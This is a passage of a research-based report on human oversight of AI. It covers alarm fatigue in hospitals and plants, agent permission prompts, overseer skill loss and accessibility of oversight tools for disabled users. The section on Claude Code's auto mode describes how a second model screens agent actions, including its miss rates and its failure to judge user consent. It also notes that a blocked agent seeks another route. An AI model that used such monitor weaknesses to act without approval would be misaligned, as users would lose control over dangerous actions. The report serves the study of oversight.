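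Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. When thresholds were set to catch 60 per cent of cases, the new version's PPV was between 13 and 26 per cent, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old one. The new version was better at every site, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one in August 2025, while 95 had the new one.

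Those percentages count each hospital visit once, but nurses deal with alerts one at a time. Staff using the new version would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar gap at three hospitals near Boston. The PPV was 14.5 per cent per stay but about 4 per cent per prediction, or 24 false alerts for each true one. A hospital that buys such a model based on the per-stay figure may not expect so many false alerts.

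Hospitals could reduce the number of alerts by muting further ones about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this, having found that an eight-hour pause would greatly reduce the number of alerts without making them more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same pause, the model became little better than chance at distinguishing patients with imminent sepsis from those without. They think early false alerts caused later, important ones to be muted. Their hospitals used the general version of the model, while the four health systems had adjusted it to their own patients, so muting may do less damage elsewhere. A hospital would have to test the pause on its own records.

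Alerts can still be useful. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that across five hospitals using a different sepsis system, TREWS, death rates were 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours. Response times were not randomised, and staff may respond faster on well-run wards or to patients whose illness is easier to recognise, so the alerts may explain only part of the difference.

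### One alarm every ten minutes

Oil refineries and chemical plants have gone further than hospitals and quantified how many alarms one person can handle. In July 1994, lightning disrupted a refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. For hours afterwards, alarms came every two or three seconds, and the operators failed to notice that a vessel was filling with liquid. In the last 11 minutes before it overflowed and caused an explosion, two operators had 275 alarms to deal with, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*.

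Five years later a trade association of plant operators, EEMUA, published a guide to alarm systems known as EEMUA 191. An American standard, ISA-18.2, followed in 2009. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) sets out the main limits from these documents and their international equivalent:

| Measure, per operator | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes, plant stable | about 1 | more than 2 |
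| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer (ISA) | more than 20 |
| Time in "flood", meaning more than 10 alarms in ten minutes | under 1% | more than 2.5% |

The target is one alarm every ten minutes because an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond. EEMUA 191 also aims for fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset, according to the equipment maker ABB. The San Francisco intensive care units had 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or 1.3 every ten minutes. By these standards, a nurse with two patients would be well into the "poor" range.

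The limits also depend on a strict definition of an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act, which would rule out most of the hospital alarms. Plants that exceed the limits review their alarms and often find that a few cause most of the trouble. HPOG's *Alarm handling* describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms produced 85 per cent of the alarm activity, and one of them sounded 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15 per cent, which reduced the average alarm rate by 26 per cent.

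Laws on AI oversight contain nothing like this. One reason is that safety law in the process industry also generally leaves the numbers to others. HSE, Britain's safety regulator, expects an alarm system "to accommodate human capabilities and limitations" (*Why is alarm management an issue?*) and refers companies to EEMUA 191, an industry guide, for the detail. By this comparison, AI oversight lacks an equivalent guide, though the draft European standard may come to fill that role.

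A single figure would also be hard to justify because the AI Act covers such varied work. According to Chemical Engineering, even the industrial targets are based largely on the experience of the companies that helped write them, and the IChemE Safety Centre tells other industries to adjust them. Few organisations that use AI have published comparable experience.

The method for calculating a limit on warnings would transfer to other systems more easily than a specific number. The staffing arithmetic for job applications works for warnings too. If a warning takes five minutes and an overseer has 40 usable minutes an hour, the limit is eight warnings an hour. A regulator could require deployers to set such a limit and record how often they exceed it, without knowing the right figure for every kind of system. But the provider often designs the alerts while the deployer hires the staff, so either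 can blame the other when there are too many warnings.

### Agents that ask permission

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, have created the same problem for people using their own computers. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users to approve every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. These requests work like warnings issued for every action, with no attempt to detect which actions are dangerous. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the PPV of the requests is 0.1 per cent.

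Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of its requests to run commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As with prescribing alerts, the figure alone proves little, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

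The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so programmers protecting their own files might do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the decline during the session is consistent with alarm fatigue. Users do object in other situations, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work. Plans come up less often than commands, and people usually have an opinion about how they want a job done.

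Many users had already found ways to stop the requests. About a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks, and nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approve certain commands automatically. Most of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. Developers can also confine an agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer where it can do little damage, but a sandbox takes effort to set up and gets in the way when the agent needs the internet.

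In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for most individual and team users to "auto mode". The agent can read files and edit those within the project without approval, and a second AI model checks riskier actions. If the second model blocks an action, the agent looks for another way. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, or when the agent asks for help. OpenAI's competing product, Codex, has a similar automatic review.

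Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports figures for the trade-off between misses and false warnings. The check has two stages, a quick filter and then a slower review of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. Adding the review cut false flags to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. If ten commands in 10,000 were dangerous, the filter alone would flag about 860 commands and catch nine of the ten. The full check would flag about 48 and catch eight. About one in six of its flags would be right, a better rate than most hospital alarms achieve.

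In the experiment with planted commands, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of them. Anthropic also compared real sessions flagged by its safety systems, and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the company has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. The planted commands were also easier to recognise than real mistakes. The 17 per cent miss rate does come from actions that agents really attempted, but only 52 of them. Still, the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is too large for these limitations to explain, and a person who approves everything adds no protection.

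However, the user loses the chance to answer the question that the software handles worst, which is whether they agreed to a dangerous action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) may not want it to overwrite the project's history. Only the user knows this, and they could have answered at once if the request had appeared.

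People who see fewer requests also know less about what the agent has been doing. Gaube and colleagues point out that a person can take over safely only with enough awareness of the situation. When the software calls a user back after three blocked actions, that user may have been away for an hour. Deciding what counts as risky also shifts from the user to the company that writes the blocking rules, although users can edit those rules.

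A programming tool does not normally count as high-risk under the AI Act, but a benefits agency could use the same design and let software choose which decisions a caseworker sees. The caseworker might oversee those few cases very well, but oversight of the rest would depend on the software. The agency would not learn what the software had missed unless someone checked a sample of the cases it did not show the caseworker.

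Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That makes sense if these reviews are rare enough for people to give them the same attention they give plans. A user who has already clicked through fifty requests in an afternoon will probably click through a high-stakes review too.

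## How expert must an overseer be, and does the expertise last?

An overseer who pays full attention to a rare warning still has to know enough to judge it. The AI Act calls this "competence", a word that can cover three kinds of knowledge. A radiologist checking an AI tool needs to know the subject, such as what a tumour looks like. It also helps to know how the tool fails, for instance that it often misses tumours in dense tissue. Finally, the radiologist needs to know how to intervene: how to reject a mark, whom to tell about a repeated mistake, and when to stop using the tool.

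Organisations usually give the role either to experts in the subject or to "oversight experts" trained to detect AI failures, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025). An oversight expert may notice that a tool's scores have shifted since an update but be unable to say whether a scan shows cancer. Subject experts may know their field but not the AI tool. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers use a score that predicts severe violence by a partner. The EDPS reports that they often lacked the training to interpret it and were unsure how much weight to give it. The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019 knew how to fly, but they had little training on the software that pushed the nose down and struggled to override it.

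Knowing the subject doesn't tell people how to oversee an AI system. Faas and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. They often began by checking every test, but found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak and look there. One of their main requests was a clear explanation of their task.

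The AI Act doesn't specify how much an overseer must know. Article 14 mentions the system's limitations and the means to intervene, and Article 26(2) requires "necessary" competence, but neither sets a qualification, a test or a minimum score. An employer could appoint a software specialist who knows nothing about the job, or a manager who has never seen the tool's error rates, and argue that either was competent enough.

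### Bainbridge's argument

Even an overseer who starts with all three kinds of knowledge may not keep them. The psychologist Bainbridge made the classic argument for this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about people who supervise automated industrial plants.

Bainbridge argues that designers who consider people unreliable automate as much of the work as they can. This removes the easy parts of the job and leaves the operator with the hard parts that the designers could not work out how to automate, which she calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks".

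The operator then loses the practice needed for the hard parts. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a skilled operator may be a beginner again after a long period of monitoring. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators also lose track of what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking over, but there is no time for that in an emergency. People usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual even though their skills have declined.

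Finally, Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task" when a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator. The computer can weigh more factors, more quickly, than any person can follow, so nobody can confirm in real time that it is applying its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if the company automated those decisions because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for rejecting one.

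She also worried that the next generation would never acquire the skills that the first people to monitor automated plants relied on. Those people had gained their skills by running the plants by hand.

Strauch, a retired NTSB accident investigator, reviewed her argument more than three decades later, in a 2017 article, and found the problems unresolved. He cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automated one.

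The argument does not apply equally to every overseer. A hiring manager who still interviews candidates gets regular practice at judging them, unlike an operator who only watches a screen. The last step is also weaker than it looks, because a machine that is better on average can still be worse in the unusual case where it fails. Bainbridge thought people could keep their skills through regular manual work or simulator practice. But she wanted a reliable automatic response for failures that unfold within seconds. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

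### Polish doctors before and after AI

Researchers can use colonoscopy to test whether people lose skill, because its quality is easy to measure. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

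Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The tool was then switched on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

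| | Examinations | With at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before they started using it, although this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

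But this was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of about the same length. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas for reasons that the adjustment missed. Detection fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, which would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, and these are the adenomas most likely to matter.

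If the fall was real, lack of practice is an unlikely cause. Nearly half of the examinations after the change were still done without AI, and three months is a short time to forget a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. So "deskilling", in the sense of losing an ability through disuse, may be the wrong name for what they found.

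Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter responding to the study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who can rely on a tool to spot growths may spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that staff need when the tool is missing or wrong. The doctors may have shifted their effort in this way, but the Polish data do not show where their attention went. In a reply to the letters, members of the original team described their work as "hypothesis-generating".

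### Does the effect last?

A Norwegian trial suggests any effect may be temporary. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure Norway's quality registry uses in place of the adenoma rate.

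| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but after adjustment for differences between patients, almost none of the gain remained. The experienced doctors did no better with AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

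Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. People may relax while a tool is part of their routine and recover once it is gone. But the trial is too small to settle the matter. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a drop of about five percentage points, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

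A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved, while those with low rates did not, according to an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025). The study took place at a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI system. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the study's data, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without AI as in those with it. The letter suggests that the tool may draw attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones.

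These studies provide little evidence that experienced people permanently lose a skill within months of getting an AI tool. They are less informative about Bainbridge's next generation, because even the inexperienced Norwegians had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, and the Japanese study did not include beginners. A doctor who has used AI since the first day of training might have no earlier level of skill to return to.

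### When the system is better than its overseer

An overseer may keep every skill and still be worse at the task than the system. In the trial reported in Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), GPT-4 working alone outscored physicians. Newer models have long since surpassed GPT-4.

Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95 per cent of the time, its overseer is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 23 per cent of cases, and the system will be right in 83 per cent of those. If the overseer overrides the system at every disagreement, accuracy falls from 95 to 80 per cent.

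Disagreements are still useful, because the system is wrong about 17 per cent of the time when it and the overseer disagree, compared with 1.3 per cent when they agree. A less able overseer can therefore identify the cases that deserve a second look, but should have another reason before overriding the system. That reason might be a mistake in the data the system used, or a fact it did not have, such as an applicant's explanation for a gap in employment.

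An overseer can also check a better system's work if checking is easier than doing. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method of two readers, and the reading workload fell by 44 per cent. The review hypothesises that AI helps here because a reader can quickly inspect the spot it marks, whereas checking a language model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Inspecting the marks does not help a reader find tumours that the AI leaves unmarked.

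In mathematics, software can now check proofs as well. For some of the proofs that AI systems produced in 2026, a program such as Lean has confirmed that every line follows from the ones before, so people can trust the steps without being able to follow the whole proof. But Lean checks only the statement it is given, and a person still has to judge whether that statement means what it should.

Suppose someone wants a proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are two apart, like 11 and 13. They use Lean to check a proof that infinitely many pairs of different primes, p and q, satisfy (q − p)² ≤ 4. In ordinary arithmetic this is a fair translation, because it means the primes are at most two apart. But Lean's basic counting numbers have no negatives, so it treats 3 − 5 as 0. Every pair in which q is the smaller number therefore satisfies the condition, which makes the statement trivial,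 and even a correct proof of it would show nothing of interest. To notice the problem, a person needs to know both what the mathematician meant and how Lean handles subtraction, but doesn't need to be better than the AI at finding proofs.

This division of labour depends on an exact statement of what counts as correct, which nobody has for a good employee or a deserving benefits claim. In such cases, a system can also be designed to predict the wrong thing. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an American algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment would cost. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients. When researchers simulated a version that used illness instead of cost, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The original predicted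 costs accurately, and a nurse checking one patient at a time would have been unlikely to notice the problem. Someone who understood health care could have questioned the use of cost, even if they couldn't predict anything better than the algorithm, but they would have needed access to decisions its designers had made long before.

### What training achieves

Training can help people detect errors, though perhaps only the kind they practise on. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the system miss faults, while the others were only told that it might fail. Those who had seen the misses later checked the alarms more carefully and overlooked fewer faults. But they were just as likely as the others to follow a wrong diagnosis, a kind of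 failure they had not encountered in training.

Telling people that a system can fail was less effective than letting them see it fail. This result bears directly on the AI Act's duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, but the study had only 24 participants, so the result needs support from larger studies. A research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes, however, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in either beginners or experts. Both findings can be true, since training may reduce one kind of error without preventing the bias as a whole.

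General courses on AI have weaker support. The Pakistani physicians who followed flawed advice had all taken one, and the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from a language model if they have AI training. That is a reason to offer the training, but benefiting from a model's help is a different skill from rejecting its flawed advice.

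There is very little evidence on how long improvements in error detection last. Results so far give little reason to expect that working with a good system will itself train the overseer. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged possible misinformation with and without a chatbot over four weeks. They were much more accurate with its help, but their accuracy on new items without it declined steadily.

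Bainbridge thought people would neither understand nor remember much of the theory they were taught without practical exercises. Simulators help, but they cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems. She also thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. But an employer is likely to cut training once a system has worked well for a year. Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the necessary training, but does not specify how often they must repeat it or whether anyone must test what they remember.

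## Can disabled people use the tools of oversight?

An overseer can know the subject, the system and how to intervene, and still be unable to use the oversight software. Gaube and colleagues list monitoring dashboards, warning systems and audit logs among the usual tools. In their recruitment example, a hiring manager who assesses individual applicants gets warnings, while a technician follows the AI system's overall performance on a dashboard.

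Designers often build oversight tools for someone who can see the whole screen, tell its colours apart, hear an alarm, use a mouse and respond quickly. Many blind people use a screen reader, software that turns what is on a screen into speech or braille. The table lists common features of oversight tools, the people they can shut out, and other ways to give the same information.

| Feature | Who may be unable to use it | What could carry the same information |
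|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of charts | Blind people; people with low vision, who may magnify one corner of the screen; people who find crowded screens hard to follow | A short written summary of what has changed, with a table to search by keyboard |
| Red, amber and green scores | Colour-blind and blind people | The word or number beside the colour |
| Heat map over an image | Blind and colour-blind people, and many with low vision | A description of the marked area, adjustable colours, or a version to explore by touch |
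| Scrolling log | Blind people; people with dyslexia or attention-related disabilities | A log that pauses, has headings and can show only the events that need a decision |
| Prompt that soon disappears | People whose motor impairment slows their typing or pointing; screen-reader users; people who need longer to read or decide | A prompt that stays, with the system's action on hold until someone answers |
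| Audible alarm | Deaf and hard-of-hearing people | A flashing light, a message on the screen or a vibration |

Some of these changes are easy, such as printing "red" next to a red mark. Others help one person and hinder another. Speaking every new warning aloud is useful to a blind overseer but may stop a colleague with an attention-related disability from concentrating, so each needs to be able to change the settings. If the harm happens within seconds, a longer time limit won't help, and the machine would have to slow down or stop while it waits for the overseer.

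Some jobs require sight. No interface will let a blind person read a mammogram as a radiologist does. But decisions about benefits, credit and recruitment rest mostly on words and numbers, so when a tool for that work relies on colour or charts, that is a design choice.

### Explanations designed for the eye

Researchers who test whether people understand an AI system's explanations have rarely included disabled people. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 such tests published between 2019 and 2024. Three discussed accessibility, mainly for colour-blind people, and only one of those had participants who reported a visual impairment.

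SHAP, the most common method, appeared in 33 of the 79. It calculates how much each piece of information pushed a result up or down. Software usually shows this as a bar chart, but a list with entries such as "gap in employment, minus 12 points" would work as well. Heat maps are harder to replace because they colour the parts of an image that influenced the result, which means little to someone who cannot see what is in those parts. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a paper on tools for blind and low-vision people who design 3D objects, points out that blind people already cannot check an AI's account of an image for themselves, and that heat maps make this worse.

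Peixoto and colleagues also built a prototype and discussed it with experts and people with sight loss. In their preliminary findings, people who could not see the screen understood simplified explanations better than detailed ones. That makes sense for anyone who has to listen to an explanation from beginning to end. But people can understand an explanation without noticing that it is wrong, and short, clear ones misled clinicians in the antidepressant experiment. A compromise would be to give the short version first and the detail on request. One of the six blind and low-vision people interviewed by Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, asked for this.

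### Approving what an agent does

Most of the direct evidence about disabled people supervising AI comes from programming. Approving or refusing the steps a coding agent proposes is close to what the law expects an overseer to do.

Haque and Csallner (2026), in *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools*, collected complaints and requests that users of five such tools had posted publicly by mid-June 2026. A keyword search found 2,652 candidates, and three language models each classified the same 600 as concerning visual accessibility. A person checked 50 of the 600 and found that 47 clearly did. Of the 600 reports, 262 were about screen readers and similar aids, 215 about colour and contrast, and 90 about text size and layout.

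Some of the barriers affect the approval itself. In some dialogs, keyboard focus (the place on the screen where key presses take effect) moved away before the user could reach the permission control, so the user had to search for the control before they could refuse anything. Other approval dialogs had too little contrast between text and background. Some buttons appeared only when a mouse pointer passed over them, so people who control their computer by voice could not use them.

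Other barriers make it hard to see what the agent has done. Coding tools commonly show added and removed lines in different colours, and one colour-blind developer said his main difficulty was telling them apart. A plus or minus sign in front of each line would solve this. A visually impaired user of OpenAI's Codex could not tell when the agent had finished, so they regularly copied its output into a text editor and had it read aloud to check whether anything had changed. When people enlarged the text, headers and status messages sometimes filled most of the window and left little room for the conversation.

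These reports cannot show how common each barrier is, because they come from people who managed to use the tools at least a little and then complained. They leave out anyone who gave up earlier. One screen-reader user preferred the AI in Cursor, a code editor, but had to use GitHub Copilot because Cursor was not accessible enough.

Companies also handle the reports differently. Project maintainers joined the discussion of 66.4 per cent of the Copilot reports, but only 4.2 per cent of the Claude Code reports and 2.8 per cent of the Codex reports. Automated accounts closed 73.8 per cent of the Claude Code reports, typically after about a month. Haque and Csallner caution that a report may be closed without anyone fixing the problem, or may still get attention while it is open.

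### Reviewing with a screen reader

For *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025), Chen, Qiu and colleagues watched 16 screen-reader users, 13 of them blind, work on a programming task with Copilot for about an hour. The participants then used Copilot in their own work for two weeks, and 15 of them came back for another interview. During the task, participants spent an average of 11.7 minutes reviewing the AI's output, more than on anything else, and 7.5 minutes writing instructions and choosing settings.

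A sighted programmer can glance from the code to the AI's explanation and on to the terminal, the window that shows the results of commands. A screen reader presents one of these at a time. One participant read that the agent had succeeded, and did not discover the error shown in the terminal until the interviewer pointed it out. Copilot announced "Action required" when it needed permission to run a command, but then kept announcing progress, and participants could not tell that it was waiting for them. The interviewer had to keep telling them what was happening, and one participant called the interviewer "my accessibility feature."

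Another participant said that reviewing changes in a different tool, Cline, was so awkward that he often accepted them automatically. He read the files and tested the code afterwards, but found it harder to notice what had changed. In a log of approvals, this would look like automation bias. A more usable review screen might have helped him, but a training course on over-reliance would not have, because he already knew he ought to check.

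*The Impact of Generative AI Coding Assistants on Developers Who Are Visually Impaired* (Flores-Saviaga, Hanrahan and colleagues, 2025) reports similar problems from 90-minute sessions with ten developers, six blind and four with low vision. Blind users often move around the screen with the Tab key, which also accepts suggestions in Copilot. One blind developer thought he had just accepted one by accident. A developer who magnified his screen missed messages that appeared outside the enlarged part. Several wanted what the researchers call "AI timeouts", periods without suggestions, and one already turned off his speech output when he needed to think. An overseer who turned off speech output would risk missing a warning.

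Both groups still wanted the AI. All ten developers in the shorter study completed their programming task. One compared himself to a pilot who lets the plane fly itself but watches where it is going. Others liked getting help with dull work such as documentation, and the researchers suggest that an assistant may spare people from asking colleagues so often. In the two-week study, a blind programmer who had mostly avoided visual design could now produce usable screens. He had Copilot make the changes and inspect screenshots of them, checked the code himself, and then asked a sighted colleague to look at the result.

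The two-week study also suggests that people become more careful about control as they gain experience. During the first task, participants used Copilot's most autonomous mode more than any other. Two weeks later, 12 of the 15 often used the mode that answers questions without changing files, and 10 often used the most autonomous mode. Many considered the question-answering mode safer.

The two studies had 26 volunteers between them, so they cannot show how often such problems occur. Both teams also chose Copilot and its editor partly for their accessibility, so people who have to use a less accessible tool at work may have more trouble than these participants did.

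### The same quota, more minutes

Time limits can exclude people from a tool they are able to use. Before their study, Chen, Qiu and colleagues had sighted engineers try the four programming tasks with Copilot. The engineers finished three of the tasks in about 20 to 30 minutes and fixed most of the faults in the fourth within 40. The screen-reader users in the study had about an hour, and only one of the 16 met every requirement.

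The comparison is not a fair measure of speed with and without sight. The engineers each had more than five years' professional experience. The participants included students and two masseurs, most participants were new to the more advanced features, and the researchers had asked them to think aloud. The comparison does show that timing a task on one group of staff and expecting the same speed from everyone could be misleading.

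Suppose a benefits office expects each reviewer to handle 60 cases in five hours, because a sighted reviewer needs five minutes per case. A blind colleague who listens to the same information needs eight minutes, since the software spreads it over several panels. If she checks every case properly, she finishes 37 and misses the quota by 23. To reach 60, she could check 34 properly and give the other 26 one minute each.

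The office's statistics would then show that both reviewers had done their 60 cases, and no one would notice that the 26 claimants had lost most of their human check. If she did the work properly instead, the statistics would make her look slow.

Part of the delay comes from the software. If she spends two of the three extra minutes finding the right panel, a better layout would cut her time to six minutes a case and let her finish 50 cases. That would leave ten cases, so the office would have to lower her quota, which disability law may require anyway, or give those cases to someone else. These figures are invented, and a practised listener may lose little time on plain text. An employer would need to measure the difference with its own software and staff.

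A quota can also discourage overrides. If each override needs a typed justification, as it did in Poland's job centres, overriding takes longer for someone whose motor impairment slows their typing, while agreeing still takes one click. Dictation or a short list of reasons could reduce the extra time.

### Checking an image without seeing it

Many blind people already check AI output every day when they use apps that describe photographs, read labels and identify objects. For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 people, all but one of them totally blind, about how they find the apps' mistakes.

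Some users test an app where they already know the answer. One tried it in a familiar bar, and it listed brands that the bar didn't sell. Others use touch and hearing, such as shaking a tin to tell beans from tomatoes or recognising a shirt by its material. They also learn which errors to expect. Text-reading software often mistakes "m" for "rn", so a listener who hears "dot corn" knows that the address ends in "dot com". One participant called the number that an app had read out as their office extension, reached the school counsellor, and so learned that the app was wrong.

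The people Sakib and colleagues interviewed used similar methods. One scanned the barcode on a tin before asking the AI what was in it. Another took three or four photographs from different angles and believed the AI's answer if it was the same each time.

These methods all rely on evidence outside the AI's answer. Sighted overseers often fail to seek such evidence even when it is in front of them, as in the mammography experiment. A designer who assumed that checking means looking would probably not think to support the other methods. An oversight tool could link each claim to the original record, let staff test cases with known answers, or make it easy to ring the applicant.

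But people with these skills still miss some errors. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app based on GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. Its first descriptions of photographs were nearly always accurate, but 22.2 per cent of its answers to questions were incorrect. Participants still rated its information 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness on average. Many errors were plausible, such as a dose of 200 mg in place of 100 mg. Participants mostly gave low ratings when they had found out that an answer was wrong, for instance by acting on it. Newer models make fewer such mistakes.

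People may also blame themselves for the system's mistakes. Several people Sakib and colleagues spoke to assumed that a wrong answer came from their own bad photograph, and they had no way of telling a bad photograph from a bad prediction. An overseer who thinks this way would be unlikely to report a fault in the system, so it would help if the software flagged images that were too blurred or dark to use.

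Software can also do some of the cross-checking. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) asked 15 blind participants to point out unreliable claims in AI descriptions of nine difficult images. For some images, participants got one description. For others, they got a list of nine descriptions from three models, and for the rest, a single text that combined all nine and showed where the descriptions disagreed.

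| What participants received | Unreliable claims flagged per image | Rated reliability, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 5.78 |
| List of nine descriptions | 2.24 | 4.76 |
| Combined text showing disagreements | 2.62 | 3.93 |

Most of the extra flags were justified. With the combined text, participants wrongly doubted 13 of the 118 claims they flagged, compared with 5 of 24 with a single description. Part of the increase may reflect the amount of text, since nine descriptions contain more errors to find than one. The method fails when all the models make the same mistake, because there is no disagreement to show. Still, it gives a blind overseer a reason to doubt a particular claim, in words that a screen reader can read out. Exploring an image by touch may have a similar effect. *Beyond Being Accurate* cites a system called ImageExplorer, which made blind participants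 more sceptical of AI errors than captions did.

The people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether the AI should also state how confident it is. Some thought a percentage would save them time, because they could ignore a poor reading at once. Others did not want more to listen to, and one doubted that a system could measure its own accuracy without the correct answer to compare with.

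Agents are harder for blind people to check. Taking photos from several angles doesn't help them check an agent's decision, and calling a sighted volunteer is too late once the agent has sent a message or paid a bill. Sakib and colleagues therefore want agents to explain each step in a form that blind people can question, and to ask before doing anything irreversible.

### Where the evidence runs out

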